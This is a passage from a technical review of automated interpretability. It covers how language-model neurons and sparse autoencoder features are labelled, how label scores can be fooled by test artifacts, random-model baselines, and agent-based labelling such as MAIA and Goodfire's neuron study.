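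Giving the explainer all the evidence improved both scores for Gemma's features, by up to 10 points over the best single kind of evidence. But for Llama's neurons, the vocabulary projection alone did better on the output test, and for Llama's residual features, top examples did about as well as anything except the joined labels.

Neurons' high input scores don't mean they are easier to label. A neuron has some activation on every sentence, so a wrong label would pass about half the time by luck. A sparse feature with a wrong label would usually fail, because its activation would be zero on all ten sentences and a tie doesn't count as a pass.

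Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared labels from top examples with labels from the vocabulary projection for 100 Gemma features, considering only labels that had passed both tests. The two labels were similar in 41% of cases. In 23%, the projection gave a broader concept, such as birdwatching where the top examples suggested bird species. In another 23%, the labels described different aspects that made sense together, and in 13% they had no clear connection.

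Researchers can also use lists of the tokens a feature promotes or suppresses to label "dead" features, which never fired on the text searched and so have no top examples. In one study, researchers took 1,850 such features from Gemma 2 and used these lists to write up to 1,600 prompts for each. The prompts activated 62% of the residual features and 9% of the MLP features. With so many prompts per feature, one activation is weak evidence that the label is right, but it does show that the feature can fire.

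The method can only describe a feature in terms of tokens, so it does not work well for features that track something else, such as a word's position in a text. The labels also depend a good deal on how the explainer's prompt is worded.

### Scoring a label by its effects

Paulo and colleagues also found features that are easier to describe by their effects than by the contexts that activate them. One feature in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B makes the model produce words associated with reputation. It fires in contexts where such words are likely to come next, but these contexts have no simple description, and the label based on them had a detection score of only 0.6. An explainer that sees the feature's effect on the output can label it from the words produced, without having to work out how the model predicts them from the context.

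They therefore wrote labels from the effects of changing a feature's value and devised a test for them, called intervention scoring:

S = E[log p(z | steered text)] − E[log p(z | ordinary text)]

Here z is the label, and p(z | text) is the probability that a scoring language model assigns to it given a text. The studied model generates the steered text while researchers change the feature's value, and the ordinary text without that change. E is the average over prompts and generated texts. If the label "reputation" has a probability of 1 in 1,000 after ordinary text and 1 in 50 after steered text, the difference in log probability is log 20, or about 3.

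Pushing any feature hard enough makes it easy to label, because the model ends up repeating the same few words. The researchers therefore compare features only at the same strength, which they measure by how far the push shifts the model's predictions for the next token (the average Kullback–Leibler divergence). At equal strength, features of a trained autoencoder scored higher than those of a random one, and their own labels scored higher than labels assigned at random.

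Across features, intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores. The intervention scores were for labels written from a feature's effects, and the fuzzing scores were for labels written from its triggers. The correlation suggests that some features with poor fuzzing scores do have a clear role, which labellers miss because they look only at the input. Because the two scores were for different labels, it doesn't mean that a good description of the triggers makes a bad description of the effects. The evidence comes from one layer of one model, but it is a reason not to dismiss every feature with a low fuzzing score as meaningless.

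### Reading a feature from its weights

Vocabulary projection uses only the direction that a feature adds to the model's activations. A sparse autoencoder also has a second set of weights, the encoder, which determines when each feature fires. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) use both. They compare the encoder's weights with the vector the model stores for each input token to see which tokens activate the feature, and project the feature's direction onto the vocabulary to see which tokens it promotes. Neither step needs any text or a second language model, so the choice of dataset can't affect the result.

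Under one definition, a feature is "semantic" if its ten highest-scoring tokens are spelt alike and have similar representations, and its scores are concentrated on a few tokens. One such feature promotes "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled". By this definition, 24% of the features in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B are semantic on the output side.

These percentages don't show what share of features are meaningful. Liu and Deng set each of the three cut-offs at the median for a layer two thirds of the way through the model, so at most half of that layer's features could pass. The spelling rule probably also excludes many good concepts, such as a feature that promotes city names.

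The differences between layers are more informative, because they stayed similar when the researchers changed the cut-offs. In Llama 3.1, almost no features in the early layers promote a coherent set of tokens, though many respond to one. In the last layer, over half of the features promote such a set. This may be why Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that labels from vocabulary projection did worse in early layers. In Gemma 2, which uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to predict them, the shares of features that promote a coherent set and that respond to one are both high in the first and last layers and low in the middle.

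Liu and Deng tested how features affect a model's output by switching them off. Switching off a semantic feature changed the logit of its top token more than switching off a comparable non-semantic feature did in 88% to 100% of pairs.

Some features have effects that no list of tokens would reveal, because they act on the model's attention heads. For each token, a head computes a query and compares it with the keys of earlier tokens, which determines which of them it uses. Liu and Deng used the weights to identify features that should strongly affect the queries or keys in the next layer. Removing one of these features changed the attention it was expected to affect far more than removing a matched feature did, typically at least 43 times as much for queries and 9 times as much for keys. Such a feature might have a definite function in the model but no good label based on either its triggers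 or the words it promotes.

### Is the label bad, or the feature?

When a label does badly on a test, either the label or the feature could be at fault. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, use four scores to tell which:

- **Clarity**: a language model writes texts from the label, and the score measures how well the unit's activations separate them from ordinary texts. If a written text has the higher activation 90% of the time, clarity is |2 × 0.9 − 1| = 0.8.
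- **Responsiveness**: the calculation is the same, but the texts come from a real dataset, and a language model judges which of them express the concept.
- **Purity**: this uses the same real texts and measures how far the strongest activations are limited to the concept. The score is the average precision, which falls whenever an unrelated text ranks above one that fits.
- **Faithfulness**: the researchers set the unit to several different values and count how often the model's continuations express the concept. The score is (R − R₀) / (1 − R₀), where R is the highest share they reach and R₀ is the share with the unit switched off. If steering raises the share from 10% to 55%, the score is 0.45/0.90 = 0.5.

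Four examples show how different problems lead to different scores:

| Feature | Problem | Low scores |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | Fires on "under someone's belt", but the label is "belt" | Clarity |
| 1776 | Fires on "each" and on many unrelated words | Clarity, purity |
| 7657 | The label gives only the main one of several meanings | Purity |
| 10647 | The label is too broad | Responsiveness, purity |

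Feature 128 has a bad label. A language model asked for texts about belts will probably write about clothing, which won't activate the feature. But real texts that activate it strongly do contain the word "belt", so responsiveness and purity are high. A more exact label would fix the problem.

Puri and colleagues attribute feature 7657's low purity to the feature rather than its label, since unrelated texts activate it as well as texts that fit the label. Low purity alone can't prove this, because a feature with a single meaning also gets low purity if its label is too narrow, like "dogs" for a unit that responds to pets. Likewise, a polysemantic feature can get a perfect purity score if its label lists every meaning. One should therefore try a broader label, or several labels like PRISM's, and see whether purity improves before concluding that the feature is the problem.

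A label with a high simulation score can still have low purity. Puri and colleagues took Transluce's labels for Llama 3.1 neurons and compared the top tenth by simulation score to the whole sample. The top tenth had only slightly higher clarity and responsiveness, and lower purity. The researchers' own labels had much higher responsiveness and purity than Transluce's, and slightly lower clarity. However, they had used FADE to improve their prompt, so their labels could be expected to score well on it.

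## Audits of the scores given to labels

When a scorer sorts 84% of passages correctly, the label deserves the credit only if there was no easier way to get 84%. Feldhus and Kopf warn that a high simulation score may reflect the simulator's own pattern-matching rather than the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, looked for easier ways by writing simple rules that ignore the label and the words of the passage. The rules use only traces left by the program that built the test, such as how many tokens it marked.

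### Counting the marks

Most of the data came from fuzzing, in which the scorer judges whether the marked tokens in a passage fit the label. Neuronpedia had stored 1,001 fuzzing runs for 500 random features of a GPT-2 Small autoencoder. A typical run has 20 passages that activate the feature and five that don't.

In an activating passage, the program that builds a run marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the passage's maximum. A non-activating passage has no activations, so the program marks n tokens at random positions, where n is the average number of active tokens in the activating passages, rounded up. That average includes active tokens below the 30% threshold, which get no mark, so n is usually too high.

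Suppose the activations in one passage are 10, 4, 2 and 1, with zeros elsewhere. The passage has four active tokens, but only two reach the threshold of 3, so it gets two marks. If the other activating passages are similar, every non-activating passage gets four marks, and anyone who notices the difference can sort the passages just by counting marks. In the stored runs, non-activating passages averaged 3.6 marks and activating ones averaged 1.9.

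| Method | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Language-model scorers, using the label | 0.838 |
| "Yes" unless the passage has exactly n marks | 0.969 |
| "Yes" if it has fewer marks than the run's largest count | 0.905 |
| "Yes" if its marks form one unbroken span | 0.924 |
| "Yes" if its middle token has a mark | 0.979 |

The rule that scores 0.969 requires n, which the program calculates from the activations. The rule that scores 0.905 uses only the marks in the run. Chen thought of this second rule after seeing the data, then tested it unchanged on 500 more features, where it scored 0.902 against 0.844 for the language models. On 27 runs for a larger model, Gemma 2 2B, the rule that uses n scored 0.981 against 0.794, but the second rule's lead was too uncertain to support a conclusion.

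Neuronpedia had not stored which tokens the program marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks. The reconstruction is convincing because a version of Neuronpedia's scoring code produced the same marks on every passage and reproduced the order in which Neuronpedia had stored the passages.

### Position and order

The middle token reveals which passages are activating because Neuronpedia cut its GPT-2 passages to 17 tokens around the highest activation. The peak is on the ninth (middle) token in 91.3% of the activating passages. In the non-activating ones, a fixed random seed puts the marks in the same places, almost never in the middle. If the marks were placed truly at random, the rule's score would drop from 0.979 to 0.880.

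The cropping also affects simulation. Without using any label, predicting 1 for the middle token and 0 for all the others gives an average correlation of 0.732 with the true activations.

EleutherAI's current code no longer centres passages by default, but it has a different cue. It always puts a mark at the same position in non-activating passages, and only 4.3% of activating passages have a mark there. Chen got 0.978 from that position alone. Detection shows the scorer no marks, so these rules cannot be applied there.

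The order of the excerpts is another kind of cue in OpenAI's data for GPT-2 XL. For each neuron, the file lists the five top excerpts first, then the random ones. For 400 neurons, Chen predicted 1 for every token in the first five excerpts and 0 for the rest. This crude rule's predictions correlated with the true activations at 0.227 on average, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations.

GPT-4 did not see the order of the excerpts, so it can't have used this cue. The comparison still shows that the top-and-random score gives a lot of credit for knowing which excerpts are active, even to a predictor that doesn't know which tokens are. A predictor that knows only each excerpt's true average activation gets 0.288. Chen therefore recommends reporting the correlation within excerpts separately.

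### Did the scorers use the cues?

A cue in the test does no harm if it doesn't affect the scorers' judgments, and the number of marks doesn't seem to have affected them. Neither of the two main scorers, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B, was less likely to accept an activating passage that had n marks. The effect of the position cue is less clear. Gemini accepted activating passages 24 percentage points less often when the middle token had no mark. Those passages might be harder to judge, but Llama accepted them only 4 points less often, a difference that could be due to chance.

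Chen also rebuilt the runs so that non-activating passages got their marks from activating ones. The rules based on marks then scored about 0.5, while Llama's score changed by only 0.001. An earlier result from EleutherAI also suggests that its scorer did not rely on the marks. Random labels scored 0.51 on fuzzing, whereas a scorer that relied on the marks would have done well with any label.

Scorers trained on stored passages may be more prone to getting part of their score without using the labels. Chen trained a small network to predict which tokens in these passages a feature fires on. It scored 0.526 with labels, and an identical network trained without them scored 0.438. Some of the 0.438 could come from the text, but part of it probably comes from where the peak usually falls in a passage.

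To test whether the cues change which features score highest, Chen cut new passages at random positions from ordinary web text. Chen then used Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers, to score 49 features on both the new and the stored passages. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.732, and a test that Chen had specified in advance did not show that the cues reorder features.

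That is only mildly reassuring, because the same test detected nothing in any of 200 trials in which Chen planted a cue for half the features. The planted cue had hardly changed the ranking, though, so there was little to detect. The audit does not establish whether published rankings of features or autoencoders are right.

Chen proposes reporting the result of the best label-free rule beside every score. A score counts as evidence about the label only if it beats that rule and the advantage disappears when the scorer gets another feature's label. Jev's predictions met both conditions on the new passages. Their correlation with the true activations was 0.331 with the right label and 0.013 with a wrong one, while using the best single position for all features gave 0.015.

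Requiring a model to beat the rule may be too strict when the test is badly built. Llama failed this requirement on Neuronpedia's runs, yet removing the cues did not change its score. The wrong-label control is a more direct check, and building passages without the cues is better still.

### Good labels for an untrained model

Another way to audit a score is to repeat the procedure without the thing the score is supposed to measure. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) took models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models, and replaced their weights with random numbers. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the randomized models, and Llama 3.1 70B labelled and scored 100 features from each autoencoder.

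For the largest model, the fuzzing results for the trained and random versions overlap. The gap was wider for the smallest model.

An untrained model with random weights can still have features worth labelling because it turns the same word into similar activations each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature for that word. One such feature fired on "papers" whether the word referred to abrasive papers, academic papers or a driver's documents, and its label named the word. In a control that gave every occurrence of a token its own random numbers, scores fell almost to chance.

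As with the shuffled model that Bricken and colleagues tested, a good score shows only that the label fits the feature, and the model may have learned nothing. The variety of tokens that activate a feature is better evidence of learning. In trained models, that variety grows from layer to layer, and some features that respond to many different tokens still have labels that score well. In random models, most features continue to respond to only one or a few tokens.

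Heap and colleagues cite Bricken and colleagues' study as evidence that scores separate trained models from random ones. That is true of the study's test on promoted tokens, but not of its simulation scores. Work on chess models also found that autoencoders recover far more meaningful structure from a trained model than from a random one. Heap and colleagues reply that useful chess concepts, unlike words, need not be rare, so the comparison may not apply to language.

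They do not conclude that autoencoders fail on real models, only that a high average score can't show that they succeed.

### Features with random directions

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model unchanged and weakened the autoencoder. In one version, they started the features' directions at random and let training move them only slightly. GPT-4o mini labelled 200 features of Gemma 2 2B and used the labels to sort 100 passages for each feature. The average score was 0.88 (0.87 in the paper's summary), compared with 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder.

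The directions could change more than "slightly" suggests. The researchers required a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 between each direction and its random start, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Within this limit, a direction can have a similarity of 0.6 with any chosen direction at right angles to its start. Two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so training could tilt each direction a long way towards something meaningful.

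These labels describe when a feature fires, which the encoder determines. Training could also change the encoder, so freezing it at random values is a better test of the labels. With the encoder frozen, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. This is far worse than full training, but it shows that some labels score fairly well even when training can't change which pattern a feature responds to.

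Other tests gave similarly small gaps. One edits a feature's value to make the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language spoken there. The restricted autoencoder scored 0.73 on this test and the fully trained one 0.72. On classifying texts from a single feature, they scored 0.69 and 0.72. But across repeated training runs, several restrictions, and other layers and models, the fully trained autoencoders were significantly better in 20 of 30 comparisons on editing and 21 of 30 on classification, so the paper's claim that its baselines "match" them is too strong.

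Testing features singly may be unfair if they carry meaning in groups. Korznikov and colleagues answer that researchers label and steer single features, and that the gap in classification was still only 3 to 8 percentage points when they used the best five features together. Their first answer is enough for labels, because each label belongs to one feature. They describe their results as a criticism of current evaluation, not a verdict against autoencoders, and suggest that any new design should clearly beat these baselines.

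### A different draw, a different score

Researchers often use label scores to compare autoencoder designs, so the scores should depend more on the design than on incidental settings. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* tested this on Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B by varying the text collection, the random draw of activating examples, the explainer and the wording of the label. On all four tests, these settings together accounted for more of the variation in scores than the choice among three designs. For simulation on Pythia, the random draw of examples alone accounted for 59% of the variation and the design for less than 7%.

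To see whether the same features score well each time, they used the intraclass correlation:

ICC = (variance between features) / (variance between features + variance within a feature)

A value near 1 means that a feature's score stays nearly the same when the setting changes, and a value below 0.5 counts as poor. Each cell lists the value for Pythia first, then the value for Apertus.

| What changes | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
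|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw of examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Average scores hide how much the top-scoring features change from one draw to another. Pythia's mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four text collections. But for simulation, detection and purity, the ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as they would by chance. Picking out the "most interpretable" features after one draw is therefore close to choosing at random.

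Some of the instability is not error, since a feature for program code may really be harder to recognise on Wikipedia. That doesn't explain the instability caused by the draw, or the disagreement between two general web collections. The ICC is also low when features are of similar quality, because there is then little variance between them. The study used one scorer and one layer per model, with at most 267 features per condition.

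Detection was the most stable test overall. Fuzzing was unreliable even when only the wording of the label changed, although it had agreed best with human ratings in EleutherAI's study. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* recommends repeating a test with new draws and distrusting it if the ICC is below 0.5 or the top features overlap less than twice as much as chance predicts. This check won't reveal the cues in fuzzing because, as Chen points out, a cue present in every setting adds no variance.

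### How 92.5% can mean almost always wrong

Even a stable test without cues leaves the problem of false alarms, which is worse for rarer features. Suppose a feature is active in 1 of 10,000 passages. A scorer using its label accepts 90% of those passages and wrongly accepts 5% of the rest. Balanced accuracy is (0.90 + 0.95) / 2 = 92.5%. In a million ordinary passages, the counts would be:

| | Feature active | Feature inactive | Total |
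|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 90 | 49,995 | 50,085 |
| Rejected | 10 | 949,905 | 949,915 |

Of the 50,085 passages the scorer accepts, only 90 (0.18%) activate the feature. In a test with 100 activating and 100 non-activating passages, it would accept 90 activating passages and 5 others, so 95% of the accepted passages would activate the feature.

Someone who sees the feature fire and looks up its label can expect the label to fit 90% of the time, but using the label to predict where the feature fires will nearly always give wrong predictions. For the feature to fire on even half of the passages accepted as matching the label, the rate of wrong acceptances would have to fall from 5% to 0.009%, and 100 non-activating passages are far too few to measure a rate that small.

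Oikarinen and colleagues designed two tests that show which formulas have this weakness. Both start with the correct concept for a unit and change which inputs count as showing it. The Extra Labels Test doubles the number of these inputs by adding random ones, and the Missing Labels Test removes a random half of the original inputs. Either change makes the concept a worse description of the unit, so the score should fall. A formula passes if its score falls by more than 0.001 for over 90% of units, both real and simulated.

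With extra labels, balanced accuracy fell for only 54% of the real units, and OpenAI's top-and-random correlation fell for only 60%. Ordinary correlation, calculated on a representative sample, fell for 99.9%. Ordinary correlation passed both tests, as did Network Dissection's IoU, cosine similarity and two measures suited to rare categories (F1 and the area under the precision-recall curve).

The failures come mostly from units that rarely fire. Suppose a feature is active in 1 of 10,000 passages and its label covers exactly those passages. Broadening the label to cover twice as many lowers IoU from 1 to 0.5 but balanced accuracy only from 1 to 0.99995, because the added passages are a tiny share of those where the feature is inactive.

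Tests that generate inputs from the label, such as *CoSy*'s, have the opposite bias, towards labels that are too narrow. The generated inputs contain only what the label mentions, so these tests miss anything else that activates the unit.

Passing both checks doesn't guarantee a good formula, but the choice of formula matters in practice. Oikarinen and colleagues also used units whose correct concept they knew, such as the output neurons of an image classifier, and measured how well each formula ranked right labels above wrong ones. Ordinary correlation scored 0.88 out of 1 and the top-and-random version 0.66. But ordinary correlation needs a representative sample, which has to be very large to contain enough activations of a rare feature.

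### Scoring a feature without a label

A low score can come from a vague label, a weak scorer or a feature with no clear meaning. Paulo and Belrose removed the label from the test in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025). An evaluator sees five passages, four of which activate the feature, and has to pick the one that doesn't. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

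The researchers did the task themselves for 56 features of SmolLM2, a small language model, and found the intruder 65% of the time. Accuracy was 78% for passages from the top tenth of the activation range. It was above 80% for a third of the features and below 30% for one in seven.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores. The correlation between fuzzing scores and human ratings in EleutherAI's study was lower, at 0.69, though people and models did different tasks in that study. Claude mostly did a little worse than people, so it was probably not relying on patterns that people can't see.

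Paulo and Belrose gave the intruder about as many marks as the average activating passage, so the number of marks should do little to identify it. But they placed those marks at random. In Chen's data, an unbroken span of marks was a good sign of an activating passage, so scattered marks might still reveal some intruders.

Another version, which needs less compute, uses a small model to turn the passages into lists of numbers and measures how closely the activating passages resemble each other. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.48 with human accuracy, probably because the small model gives too little weight to the marked tokens.

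People could easily find the intruder for a feature that fires on "papers" in an untrained model, so this test also can't show that a model has learned anything. It is mainly useful for deciding what to do about a label with a low score. If people can reliably find the intruder, the feature has a pattern that the label misses, and a new label is worth writing. Otherwise, a better label may not exist.

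## Goodfire's neuron study: agents that test their own labels

A labeller who reads a fixed set of texts can't find out how the unit would respond to others, but an agent can. An agent here is a language model that works in a loop, running a small experiment, reading the result and deciding what to try next. For the invented unit whose two top texts mention dogs, an agent could write sentences about a puppy, a cat, a wolf and a goldfish, run them through the model, and change the label from "dogs" to "pets" if only the wolf left the unit at zero. OpenAI did one round of this when it had GPT-4 think up counterexamples and revise its labels, but an agent can do many rounds.

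### MAIA experiments on image neurons

*FIND* (2023), a benchmark from the MIT CSAIL group that later built MAIA, makes an agent's labels easier to check by using functions whose workings the researchers already know. Some operate on numbers or text, some measure how close an input is in meaning to a chosen concept, and some reproduce facts about the world. An agent can give a function any input and see the output, but can't see how the function works.

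*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced MAIA, an agent for studying neurons in image networks. MAIA uses GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, to write short programs that fetch the 15 ImageNet pictures with the highest activations, generate new pictures or edit existing ones. If a neuron seems to respond to bow ties, MAIA can compare the neuron's responses to a bow tie on a pet and one on a child. To limit confirmation bias, it can also have a new instance of GPT-4V describe what a set of pictures has in common, without giving it any information about the earlier experiments.

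The researchers tested MAIA on 85 artificial neurons, built from a program that finds named objects in pictures. Some respond to one thing, such as stripes, and some to either of two, such as trains or instruments. Others respond to one thing only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash. Human judges saw each neuron's correct label and chose which of two other labels was closer to it. They preferred MAIA's labels to those of MILAN, an earlier one-step method, 73% of the time. Experts using MAIA's tools by hand labelled a quarter of the neurons, about 21, and the judges preferred MAIA's label to the expert's 53% of the time. With so few neurons, I would call that a tie. The paper's margin of 0.1 percentage points can't be an ordinary 95% confidence interval, because one that narrow would take nearly a million judgements.

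The real neurons, 100 from each of three networks, have no known correct labels. To test each competing label, GPT-4 wrote prompts for pictures that should activate the neuron if the label was right, and for neutral pictures. MAIA's labels predicted the activations better than MILAN's in all three networks, and often about as well as the experts' labels. But every test picture was based on one of the competing labels, so the pictures would probably never include a trigger that all the labels missed.

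*Beyond Top Activations* checked labels against a much wider range of images, and MAIA did no better on this test than methods that pick from a fixed word list. In an earlier version of that study, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) report that MAIA at first returned no label for about 10 of 100 neurons in one network and 20 of 100 in the other. MAIA's labels improved with a better image generator, so better tools would help somewhat. Rott Shaham and colleagues warn that the agent also draws conclusions from small samples and still needs a person to catch its mistakes.

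MAIA's experiments also helped with a practical task, making an image classifier rely less on backgrounds. The researchers trained a network on pictures in which each dog breed usually appeared against a particular background, so it learned to rely partly on the background. MAIA examined 50 of its neurons and picked 22 that seemed to respond to a breed regardless of background. A classifier using only those 22 got 83.7% right on pictures with different backgrounds, compared with 73.1% for the original network and 75.7% for 22 neurons chosen by a standard statistical method. This is encouraging because choosing neurons by GPT-4's labels had mostly worked no better than chance in Huang and colleagues' tests, but the result comes from one small network.

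Labelling neurons by running experiments costs more than labelling them by reading examples. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses a MAIA agent to label visual concepts and lets it run for 25 rounds before telling it to conclude. MAIA cost $0.65 to $1.16 per neuron with GPT-4o. At that rate, labelling as many neurons as Transluce did for about $21,000 would cost $300,000 to $530,000.

### Sorting a neuron's activations into modes

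In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire used agents to label neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open language model far larger than GPT-2 XL. One of the researchers, Nick Cammarata, had started the OpenAI project in which most of GPT-2 XL's neurons got low scores.

Neurons in newer models work a little differently from GPT-2's. Each has two sets of weights, g and u, and multiplies their results:

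a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x), where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the list of numbers the layer receives and a is the activation. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero, so g acts as a gate. If g · x is 4 and u · x is −2, the activation is about −7.9. If g · x is −4, the gate is closed and the activation is about 0.14. The neuron then adds a times a fixed list of numbers to the residual stream, so a strongly negative activation pushes the model in the opposite direction from a strongly positive one.

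To test how much weak activations matter, Tigges and colleagues first switched off the weakest 92.2% on each pass through the model. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence comes from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

They then sorted the activations by what the model does with them:

1. For an activation, trace which earlier neurons caused it and which later neurons used the result. These connections form a small circuit.
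2. Group similar circuits together. Each group is a "mode" of the neuron.

PRISM, by contrast, groups texts by their content, so a neuron that has the same effect in texts about different subjects can appear to have several meanings. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives an example from Llama 3.1 8B. One neuron makes "John" more likely in two very different texts, one about the password cracker John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. Transluce's label for when the neuron activates doesn't mention John.

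In the Goodfire study, most neurons have either a single mode or one mode that accounts for nearly all of their effect. One neuron is mainly about Colorado and has a rare mode for tornadoes. Some neurons are polysemantic, but Tigges and colleagues report that these have only a few modes.

### Four tests of a label

After an agent has experimented on a neuron and written a label, a judge model has to use the label in four tests.

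In detection, the judge predicts whether the neuron will fire in a passage. It is right 95% of the time when the passages where the neuron doesn't fire are random text. EleutherAI's labels for autoencoder features had a median score of about 0.74, but EleutherAI counted weak activations as much as strong ones, so the gap is weak evidence of a difference between neurons and features. Random text is also easy to reject, and a judge with 95% accuracy can still raise many false alarms when a neuron rarely fires.

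Good detection also doesn't show that a neuron has only one meaning. *DUNE* (2026) describes a neuron in a small Gemma model that responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose. Its label still scored 0.93 on an automated test.

Mode classification addresses this more directly, because the judge has to tell a neuron's modes apart. The label "Colorado" might score well in detection because the tornado mode is rare, but it wouldn't help the judge recognise that mode.

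Simulation resembles OpenAI's ablation scoring. The judge predicts the activation on each token, and the researchers measure how much of the damage from switching off the neuron these predictions can repair. In the high-activation range, they repair 73% of what is repairable:

share recovered = damage repaired using the label / most damage that could be repaired

Suppose switching off a neuron does 100 units of damage, of which at most 80 can be repaired. A score of 73% means the predictions repair about 58 units. This is good evidence that the labels capture how strongly the neurons fire, at least where their firing most affects the model. As with OpenAI's neuron for full stops, the score doesn't show what the neurons are for.

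The last test, input synthesis, is the most impressive. Using only the label, the judge writes text meant to activate the neuron. Some of these texts produced higher activations than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, which would be very unlikely if the label were wrong. Atkinson and Feucht describe an earlier method, SASC, that also tests a label by generating text from it, but it compares the result with unrelated text, which is much easier to beat.

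But this test favours narrow labels, as do other tests that generate inputs from the label, so a label that covers only one of a neuron's modes could pass. The judge can also put more triggers into a sentence than an ordinary writer would, so a record activation is weak evidence of how the neuron behaves on normal text.

In BERT, the top examples for random directions showed patterns as often as those for neurons, and an agent might well find labels for some of these directions. Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines in their work on circuits, which is the right kind of control for the claim about modes. Their three main results use other comparisons: random text, the repairable damage and the 10-billion-token corpus. These results support the labels but can't show that neurons are better units to label than other directions.

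### Do neurons need replacing?

The rater could not think of any label for a typical neuron in the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied. This was a good reason to try sparse autoencoders. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, now argues that researchers, Cammarata included, misread the early evidence. On this view, a neuron usually starts by detecting one thing and then comes to detect related things. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would think the neuron responded to a random mixture of things.

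In preliminary audits of another model, Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron ends (positive and negative counted separately) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. These figures depend on the cutoff for ignoring weak activations and on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also activates weakly on stories of other voyages and steam engines, so whether "Titanic" is a good label depends on whether the reader needs to know about those weaker activations.

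Unlike neurons, autoencoders only approximate the model. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a language model usually made it predict text about as badly as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. He argued that small changes in loss can hide large drops in ability. The same caution applies to Goodfire's 2.9%, and Tigges and colleagues devote part of their study to restoring reasoning with some of the activations they had removed.

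Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that tracing how a model reaches an answer takes no more neurons than it would autoencoder features. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They also found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, though most of these neurons represent something related to the fact. A correct label for one neuron may therefore explain only a small part of an answer.

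*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) looks for groups of neurons that work together. In one case, six neurons and four always-on neurons largely preserved a prediction after the researchers removed the others in the same layers. For many prompts, however, they found no such small group, so some of what models do may not depend on just a few neurons.

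Other recent results fit the older view better. *DUNE* describes one Gemma neuron that responds to web styling and conversational prose, and another that responds to chemistry, biology and software. Cammarata's explanation is that neurons in small models cover broader concepts. That might explain the second neuron, which could represent technical writing, but it is hard to see what web styling and conversational prose have in common.

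*Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares ordinary neurons with those of a model designed to keep most of its neurons inactive. GPT-4o mini labelled 100 neurons and used each label to classify 20 new examples. The sparse model's neurons scored 0.866, which the paper gives as 43% better than an ordinary model with the same loss. That means the ordinary neurons scored about 0.61, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A cheap model like GPT-4o mini still struggles to label ordinary neurons from their top examples, at least in the model tested.

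The improvement may not mean that neurons have become easier to label. Goodfire used a larger model, a more thorough labeller and a test that concentrates on strong activations, and any of these could account for much of it. A fair comparison would have the same agents label neurons and autoencoder features from the same model, then test both sets of labels the same way. I suspect neurons would do much better than they did in EleutherAI's comparison, but features would still be easier than neurons to label at weak activations.

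Neurons chosen partly by their labels already have some practical use. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) had a Claude agent or a simple search program pick neurons based on their top passages, labels and contributions to the output. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering the model with them worked about as well as steering it with trained methods.

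Rare behaviour is harder for labels to cover. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a LessWrong forum post replying to the Goodfire work, points out that interpretability is meant partly to anticipate problems nobody has seen yet, including on inputs unlike the training data. A mode that hardly ever appears in ordinary text adds almost nothing to an average score, so a label can leave it out and still pass, even though that mode may be the one that matters on an unusual prompt.

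## Natural language autoencoders and SAEVerbalizer: labels read from the vector itself

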